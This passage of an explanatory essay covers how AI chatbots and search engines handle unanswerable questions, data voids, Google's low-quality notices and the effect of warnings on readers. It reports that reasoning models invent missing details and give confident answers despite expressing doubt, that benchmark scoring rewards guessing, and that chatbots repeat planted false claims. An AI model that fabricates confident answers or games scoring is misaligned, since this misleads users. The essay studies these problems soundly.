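No model was consistently good at abstaining. Some recognised almost every unanswerable question in a set about famous unknowns, but models almost never abstained on a set of medical questions with missing details. Bigger models were not noticeably better. On average, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

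Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from and found that the additional training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the training had improved accuracy. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, and they sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy but left its abstention unchanged or made it worse.

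The type of training may explain this. Among models saved at successive stages of training, abstention generally improved in the earlier stages and fell in the last one, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that such rewards teach models to give a definite answer. A system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that described when to abstain improved abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, without causing many more needless refusals.

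The result for reasoning may not apply to every kind of question or to current models. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did better than GPT-4o on two sets of questions with false premises, although the models differ in more than their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have some internal understanding that a problem is unsolvable but their answers don't state this, which suggests that better training could help. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports such an improvement on tasks that leave out necessary details.

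Search can make a model less likely to decline because it gives the model text to repeat. In one comparison by Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieved text but only 18.6% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is expected, since the text often contained the answer. But the researchers suggest that even unhelpful text may make a model more confident.

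Tests of search-grounded assistants also need a definition of abstaining. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) counts any response that expresses enough uncertainty or points out a problem with the question, but not one that answers the question as written without sufficient caveats. The 2024 answer about rocks would be hard to classify because it recommended eating them and then mentioned that some people advise against it.

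### Tests that reward guessing

Developers compare models using benchmarks, most of which score a wrong answer the same as no answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason models keep guessing, just as a student should always write something in an exam that scores this way. Of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

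Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One declines the other 40, while the other guesses and gets four of them right. If a correct answer earns one point and there is no penalty for a wrong one, the guesser wins by 64 to 60. If each wrong answer loses a point, the guesser loses by 28 to 60, and if each loses three points, its score is −44. A company that wants to lead a benchmark with no penalty for wrong answers therefore has a reason to release the guesser.

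Kalai and colleagues also explain that obscure facts are especially difficult because a model can't work them out from a general pattern. To give a stranger's birthday, for example, it must have learned that particular date. Their analysis implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. They asked an open-weight model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Search can supply some of these facts, but the scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds no convincing answer.

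They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This is the same rule as before, since a penalty of k corresponds to a target of k ÷ (1 + k). A target of 50% carries a penalty of 1, 75% a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake), and 90% a penalty of 9. They want to add these targets to the main benchmarks because companies can ignore a separate test for false statements. Setting a target also avoids estimating the real harm of each mistake, which they consider impractical because the harm depends on the question, the product and the user.

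The argument shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. Kalai and colleagues didn't train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. Companies also choose their own training rewards, and may want a model that always answers because customers prefer that. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which had as much control over those rewards as any other company. AbstentionBench offers some independent support, since models abstained less after a training stage that rewarded only verifiably correct answers.

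The scoring is also crude, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a date that is one day off the same as a dangerous medical error, and it doesn't account for hedged or deliberately vague answers.

Better scoring may do little about planted pages. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* doubts that teaching models to express uncertainty will stop them repeating propaganda, because avoiding propaganda requires knowing what is true. A penalty discourages low-confidence answers, but a model that treats the seller's page as reliable will be confident enough to answer even with a target of 90%. The penalty could teach models to discount misleading pages only if benchmarks included such pages.

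### Fewer refusals and more false claims

NewsGuard tested leading chatbots every month on false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, while the share with no response to the claim fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard describes this as a structural trade-off. Chatbots that had once cited their training cut-off or avoided sensitive subjects now searched the web and answered.

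The remaining answers debunked the claim, and their share must have risen too, from 51% to 65%. Whether the chatbots improved therefore depends on how heavily a false answer counts against them. In the table, a debunk counts as a right answer, and scores are per 100 answers.

| Penalty for a false answer (k) | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 65 |
| 1 | 33 | 30 |
| 3 | −3 | −40 |

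The two years are equal when k is about 0.8. Anyone who thinks repeating propaganda does more harm than debunking it does good should prefer the chatbots of 2024.

NewsGuard's use of "fail rate" for two different measures can obscure this. In a press release, NewsGuard (2025) counted only false claims and announced that the average fail rate had doubled. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) also counted non-responses, and by that definition the fail rate fell from 49% to 35% over the year.

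Refusals fell while false answers rose, but that doesn't prove that fewer refusals caused more false answers. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that companies had made their chatbots answer more prompts and had given them web access. Either change, or a more difficult set of claims, could have raised the rate of false answers. The results from the two previous months show how much the figures can vary.

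| Audit | False claim | No response | Debunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard (2025) based its June figures on 330 responses from 11 chatbots. Refusals and false claims both fell between June and July. False claims then rose by 15 points between July and August. The drop in refusals could account for at most five of those points, even if chatbots had given a false answer every time they stopped refusing. The August audit covered ten chatbots instead of 11, which may explain some of the difference.

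Results for individual chatbots don't fit a simple trade-off either. According to The Decoder, Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated false claims in 46.67% of its answers a year later. Fewer refusals can't explain the change, because Perplexity hadn't refused any of the 2024 prompts. New web access probably doesn't explain it either, since Perplexity began as a search product. Mistral's rate of false claims stayed at 36.67%.

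These percentages also come from few questions. NewsGuard asked each chatbot about ten false claims in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and with a prompt designed to get past the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). That makes only 30 answers per chatbot, so 46.67% is 14 answers. One widely repeated claim can move the average considerably. In August 2025, six of the ten chatbots repeated the invented story that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends mixing the prompts because they reflect different kinds of user, but the combined rate is not an estimate for ordinary questions.

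NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that chatbots repeated false claims in more than 28% of answers in January 2026. That rate was lower than in August 2025 and about the same as in June 2025. By the summer of 2026, chatbots in NPR's test debunked false claims about three quarters of the time. This suggests a chatbot can answer nearly everything and still do fairly well, although NPR used different questions from NewsGuard and didn't include prompts designed to defeat safeguards.

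### The cost of declining

A stricter threshold for answering removes right answers along with wrong ones. Suppose an assistant faces 100 obscure questions and has a 90% chance of answering each of 40 correctly, a 60% chance for each of another 20, and a 25% chance for each of the remaining 40. The table shows how its results change as it becomes more cautious, assuming it estimates these chances correctly.

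| Policy | Answered | Right | Wrong | Score if k = 0 | Score if k = 1 | Score if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 58 | 42 | 58 | 16 | −68 |
| Answer above 50% | 60 | 48 | 12 | 48 | 36 | 12 |
| Answer above 75% | 40 | 36 | 4 | 36 | 32 | 24 |

Each policy is best for one value of k. Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% prevents 8 wrong answers but also loses 12 right ones. The higher threshold is worthwhile for questions about medicines but probably not for local history. It most hurts people with unusual but legitimate questions, such as someone with a rare illness.

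The calculation also assumes that abstaining scores 0, but someone who gets no answer may find the bad page themselves. Hiding the AI Overview about eating rocks would have left users with ResFrac's page, reportedly the first ordinary result. Most adults would have dismissed dietary advice from a fracking company. But a parent who searches for Ulvexa has no such clue that a source is unreliable and, like the people Aslett and colleagues studied, may believe a false story after reading unreliable results.

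If abstaining costs c on average, the rule becomes

answer only if p > (k − c) ÷ (1 + k)

Suppose k is 3 and half the people who get no answer go on to believe the false page. Then c is 1.5 and the threshold falls from 75% to 37.5%. That is still above the 25% for a single unknown page, so the assistant should decline. If everyone believed the page, c would be 3 and abstaining would achieve nothing.

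NPR's test lets us roughly compare the alternatives. NPR counted an AI answer as a failure if it never challenged the false claim, and a search as a failure if the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. Chatbots failed less often than ordinary search, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. On average, replacing a summary with the links below it would have helped, but sending a chatbot's users to a search engine would have made matters worse. These averages cover all the answers, though, and a good abstention rule would remove only the weakest. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links, and that the questions were rare. The second objection matters less here because data voids mostly concern rare questions.

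Searching again before declining can keep an assistant from turning away questions it could answer. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he had seen cases where the only page debunking a conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and the chatbot found it. A system that stopped after one English search would have missed it. Caulfield also finds that asking a chatbot to recheck the evidence and sources usually produces a better answer. Joren and colleagues similarly suggest using the sufficiency check to decide whether to retrieve more text or answer.

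Further searches for Ulvexa would find only more of the seller's pages, so the assistant would eventually have to decline to answer. If it doesn't explain why, the parent may think it is being overcautious about health questions and go back to the forum where she first heard the name.

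## Warnings, corrected premises and filling the gap

An assistant that finds only a seller's pages about Ulvexa can tell the parent that it found no independent information about the product and suggest that she show the ingredient list to a pharmacist, instead of repeating the seller's claims or refusing to answer. She still won't know whether the supplement is safe, but she will know why the assistant can't tell her, and asking a pharmacist is a better next step than going back to the forum.

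An assistant has several options between answering in full and not answering. It can warn that a claim is weakly sourced or correct a false premise in the question. It can answer from established general knowledge while admitting that no credible source addresses the exact claim. It can also say who makes the claim, which matters most when that person has something to sell.

An assistant can count its sources for any question and warn when there are few, but it can correct a premise only if it has reason to think the premise is false. It has such a reason for questions about eating rocks but not for questions about Ulvexa.

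### Three replies about a candle

Suppose someone asks, "Why do candles burn longer when they face north?" I.e. a harmless question with a made-up premise. Suppose also that the only page about it belongs to a shop that sells candle holders with a built-in compass. An assistant might reply:

> Candles burn longer when they face north because the flame lines up with the Earth's magnetic field. This information comes from a single source.

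Anyone who stops after the first sentence has read the shop's advertisement. The warning is accurate but doesn't help much, because a single source could just as well be a physics laboratory. Another possible reply is:

> Some sources say candles burn longer when they face north, while others say direction makes no difference.

A reader would conclude that people have looked into the matter and disagree. In fact nobody has looked into it, and "some sources" means one shop. A better reply would be:

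> They don't, as far as anyone knows. Burning time depends mainly on the wax, the wick and any draughts, and the Earth's magnetic field is far too weak to affect a flame noticeably. I found no reliable test of this idea. The only page that mentions it belongs to a shop selling candle holders with a compass.

This reader learns that the answer is almost certainly no, and why. The reply also separates general knowledge about candles from the claim about north, which nobody has tested.

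That separation matters because general knowledge is sometimes wrong. If someone had asked an assistant trained only on medical texts from 1980 which bacteria cause stomach ulcers, it would probably have replied that bacteria don't cause them. If it had also said that it found no study of the question, the person would at least have known how far to trust the correction.

### Google's notices and the Snoopy question

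Google was warning people about poor search results years before it introduced AI Overviews. In April 2020 it began showing some users in the United States the message "It looks like there aren't any great matches for your search". According to 9to5Google (2020), the message appeared when Google found no particularly good match for a search. A spokesperson quoted in Search Engine Land's *Google launches search tips for when the query doesn’t return great matches* expected it to affect a "fairly small proportion of queries". The message depended on how well the results matched the search, so it would not help a parent who searched for Ulvexa, because the seller's pages match that name perfectly.

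In 2022 Google added a notice for searches where its systems lacked confidence in the overall quality of the results. It read "It looks like there aren't many great results for this search" and came with tips such as checking the source. Google said the notice did not mean any particular result was bad. Google left all the results visible, so readers still had to work out which links to distrust. A separate feature, "About this result", could help by showing who owned a source or that Google had found little information about it, but readers had to tap three dots to see it.

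The same announcement covered questions with false premises. Google's example was the search "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln", for which a featured snippet had shown the accurate date of Lincoln's assassination without correcting the claim about Snoopy. Google trained its systems to detect such premises and reported that featured snippets now appeared 40% less often in these cases. It did not say how many remained. Removing a snippet does not correct the premise, because the user gets a page of links and has to notice the mistake alone.

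Google had also begun to compare the words it highlighted in a snippet with other high-quality sources. For example, if a snippet gave "8 and ⅓ minutes" as the time sunlight takes to reach the Earth, the system checked whether other good sources agreed, even in different words. A claim that exists only on a joke page ought to fail this check, so a failure would be a useful trigger for a flag. But the check evidently did not stop the featured snippet about glue in June 2024, and the news coverage may even have looked like a consensus.

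### How rarely the notices appeared

Robertson and colleagues measured how often Google used its notices. They collected 1.4 million different queries from social media posts, dated 2006 to 2023, that linked to a page of search results, a common way of getting other people to run a search. They then entered every query into Google in three rounds.

| Notice | October 2023 | March 2024 | September 2024 |
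|---|---|---|---|
| Few or no good matches | 14,121 | 13,406 | 18,593 |
| Few good results (low quality) | 301 | 221 | 0 |
| Results changing quickly | 2 | 2 | 10 |

About 1% of queries produced a notice of any kind. The low-quality notice, which is the most relevant to fringe questions, appeared for 301 queries in October 2023, or about one in 4,800. Nearly half of those 301 appeared to come from a single campaign and led to a network of websites for the "Children's Immortality Project", whose creator argues that children die only because adults teach them about death.

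Many more searches seemed to deserve the notice. Robertson and colleagues averaged the credibility scores of the websites on each results page, and 0.83% of pages in the first round scored 0.5 or less, about 40 times as many as had Google's low-quality notice. A model they trained to recognise similar searches gave a multiple of 58 for that round. The exact multiples are doubtful because only 18% of the pages with the notice scored 0.5 or less, so the scores and the notices mostly identified different pages. Many small sites also had no score.

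Robertson and colleagues estimate that Google users might run into 38.5 million low-quality data voids a day, of which about 115,500 would have carried the notice. This assumes that ordinary searches resemble the ones people post on social media, which they probably don't, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample isn't representative.

The low-quality notice was also inconsistent. In June 2024 the researchers repeated the 301 queries roughly every four hours, collecting 73 sets of results. Of the 296 queries that returned results, 40 always produced the notice, 166 never did, and 90 sometimes did. The query "mrna prions", which probably refers to a debunked claim about vaccines and brain disease, produced it 56 times out of 73. Two people who searched for the same words on the same day could therefore get different advice about whether to trust the results. Changes in the results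 explain some of this inconsistency, since the queries that always produced the notice also had the most stable results.

Small changes in wording also seemed to matter. A search for "vril lizards", the parasites of the conspiracy theory mentioned earlier, often produced the notice, while "vril lizard" did not. Putting the singular in quotation marks brought the notice back, but it was gone the next day. In August 2024, the researchers tried to test this systematically by making nouns plural, adding typing errors, and adding or removing quotation marks in all 301 queries. None of the altered queries produced a low-quality notice, apparently because the notice had stopped appearing altogether by then. The evidence that small changes matter is therefore limited to a handful of examples.

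Google never showed the low-quality notice for queries that used an advanced instruction such as "site:", which restricts a search to one website. Someone could post a link to the search "covid vaccine detox site:naturalnews.com", and anyone who clicked on it would see results from that site alone, without a warning. Robertson and colleagues suggest that Google may have avoided warnings on these searches because a warning would plainly accuse a single website.

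The notice disappeared at the same time as a Google update, but the results had hardly improved. The average credibility score across all queries rose only from 0.782 to 0.792 between the first round and the last, and many of the queries that had carried the notice still led to poor sites. Google's undated help page, *Reliable results on Search*, still describes the notice, so Google may have brought it back or may have left the page unchanged.

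### What warnings do to readers

A warning is most useful if it lowers belief in false claims more than in true ones. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, each based on a single source, and 60 are true and 40 are false. Without a warning, readers believe 80% of the true answers and 80% of the false ones. If a warning on every answer cuts both rates to 60%, readers believe 8 fewer false answers but also 12 fewer true ones. If the assistant instead warns about only 40 answers, 30 of them false, and the warning has the same effect, readers believe 6 fewer false answers and 2 fewer true ones. So warning about every answer can do more harm than warning selectively, even if the selective warnings miss some false answers.

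Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested warnings on 4,927 people chosen to represent American adults. Participants read text from Google's AI Overviews on nine subjects, such as inflation and vaccine schedules, and rated how far they trusted it. Some saw phrases highlighted in orange to indicate low confidence, and some of them also saw phrases highlighted in green to indicate high confidence. Both versions reduced trust and willingness to share the answer, and orange alone reduced them more. No version used only green, so the study did not test the effect of high-confidence highlighting by itself, although Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low.

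Highlighting also made people click less and spend less time on the answer. They may have sensibly dismissed it, but they were less likely to investigate. Links to references increased clicks, time spent and trust, and broken or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones. In a data void, the links beside a warning may therefore reassure people and weaken its effect. A general explanation of how AI search works, including its advantages and drawbacks, made no difference to trust on average.

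The experiment measured trust, not whether people could tell true answers from false ones. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) measured this using political headlines and fact checks written by a language model. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, yet its fact checks did not significantly improve people's ability to judge accuracy, while fact checks by humans did. When the model was unsure about a false headline, people became more likely to believe it. They may have taken "unsure" to mean that a story they might otherwise have dismissed had a reasonable chance of being true. The model is now several years old, but readers may still react to hedging this way.

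Warnings above ordinary search results have a mixed record. Robertson and colleagues report that earlier studies generally found them helpful for judging low-quality or biased results. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2024) reports three online experiments with 3,196 people, using searches about COVID-19, and concludes that warning banners may backfire. According to Robertson and colleagues, warnings that a source had an unknown reputation may slightly reduce trust in accurate sources. This could affect a good local newspaper, for example.

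The effect of a warning also depends on which part of the answer it marks. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared signs of uncertainty attached to individual tokens, to relations (statements connecting one thing with another) and to the whole answer. Marking tokens made people agree with the AI more often but no better at detecting errors. Marking relations or the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. With marked relations, people also followed fewer links and did fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the AI's signs of uncertainty instead. Those signs would be a poor substitute for checking sources in a data void, where a model's confidence can be high for the wrong reasons.

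The findings on highlighted words may be compatible. Li and Aral asked how much people trusted a text, while the later experiment recorded whether people went along with the AI when making a decision, which they can do without trusting it much. Still, the findings make it hard to predict what effect a given flag will have without testing it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which reviews this research, adds that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, although citations can also increase trust when the support is weak.

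Many answers express no doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically failed to convey their uncertainty, which can lead people to rely too much on wrong answers. In Guerra and colleagues' experiment with planted pages, about a quarter of the answers that used planted content carried a warning.

### Wording that misleads

The phrase "conflicting reports" misleads when one side has evidence and the other made the story up, as in the ten chatbot answers that used this framing for claims from the Pravda network. It omits how many sources are on each side, who they are and how they got their information. The phrase is fair for ordinary discrepancies, such as two newspapers' different death tolls for an earthquake. None of the experiments on readers tested this framing, but the result for headlines on which the model expressed uncertainty suggests that it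 could make a fabricated claim more believable.

Other phrases can also mislead. "There is no evidence that Ulvexa is harmful" is true because nobody has studied it, but a parent will probably read it as reassurance. "Nobody has tested whether Ulvexa is safe" describes the same situation without reassuring them. Readers can take "unverified" to mean that someone is checking the claim. An assistant can also overstate a denial. If it wrote that scientists had debunked the idea about candles facing north, it would be inventing research, since scientists have probably never studied it.

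The position of a warning also matters because people and programs copy sentences without their surroundings, as happened with the glue snippet. "Add an eighth of a cup of glue" loses its warning when copied alone if the warning is in the next sentence, while "Glue does not belong on pizza" remains clear. A good correction therefore denies the claim in the same sentence that states it, and leaves out details, such as quantities, that someone could mistake for instructions.

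### Writing the missing page

One reliable page can help every search engine and assistant that finds it, whereas a warning has to work every time someone asks. In *Data Void Exploits*, Mannino, Garcia and colleagues (2024) simulated a contest to fill a data void. Each turn, a "disinformer" adds one page supporting a false story and a "mitigator" adds one countering it. Both try to get their pages to the top of the search results.

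The researchers used Wikipedia as a small model of the web. They chose four pairs of opposing subjects, such as optimism and pessimism, and arbitrarily gave one subject in each pair to the disinformer. They removed the pages that linked to only one of the two subjects, which created an artificial void, and let the players put them back. The simulated search engine ranked pages by

search score = ½ × (relevance + PageRank)

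where PageRank measures a page's importance from the links that lead to it. A player's visibility was the sum of 1 ÷ rank over all its pages. Pages in first and fourth place would score 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, for example, while pages in second, third and fifth place would score about 1.03. The top result therefore counts for a lot.

The mitigator could add its pages in random order, start with those with the highest PageRank, or balance likely impact against cost. Pages with a higher PageRank cost more, because it takes more money or influence to get a story onto an important site. Starting with the highest-PageRank pages outperformed the other strategies 95% of the time in the first half of the game. Balancing impact and cost was cheaper at first but less effective, and random order rarely did best.

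The disinformer still won three of the four contests in the end. Both players eventually publish everything they have, so the order of publication can't change the final result, only what people find early on, when a rumour is spreading and searches may be most frequent.

Mannino and colleagues also examined a real void around the name Nellie Ohr. Few people had heard of her before 2017, when a conspiracy theory linked her to the investigation into Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and Russia. The researchers used Google's date filter to reconstruct roughly what people would have found at different times. Pages promoting the theory filled the results first. Pages debunking it then rose, and the two groups alternated in the lead for about two years. The debunking pages were most prominent when major news organisations covered the story. In a simulation using the same pages, the debunking pages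 stayed ahead for longer when the most influential ones were published first than when they were published in their actual order. The actual order did about as well as a random one, probably because the publishers weren't coordinating.

These simulations measured rankings, not what an assistant writes or what a reader believes. The advice to use important sites does fit the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, in which assistants used planted pages far more often when those pages were on an established website. If someone at a hospital or university writes the page, it has the same advantage over a page on a new blog.

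The mitigator in the simulations also knew from the start which search terms mattered. Mannino and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that false stories often circulate first in closed groups, where people monitoring the groups can learn the terms. But nobody can monitor every parents' forum, and Golebiewski and boyd note that data voids are often hard to detect. They add that most are harmless until something, such as a news event or a reporter's use of an unfamiliar phrase, prompts many people to search. Software could find some of them. Robertson and colleagues checked the 20 results pages that their model rated most likely to need a warning and judged that more than three quarters did.

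Filling a void can make matters worse. A reporter who debunks an obscure phrase also introduces it to readers who had never heard it, and some of them will search for it. Mannino and colleagues accept that many false stories never spread far enough to deserve a response. If many parents are already asking about Ulvexa, a children's hospital should publish a page with that name in the title. But if only a dozen people have seen the seller's post, the hospital's page might publicize the product more than the post did. A general page about checking supplements would avoid this, but a search for "Ulvexa" might not find it.
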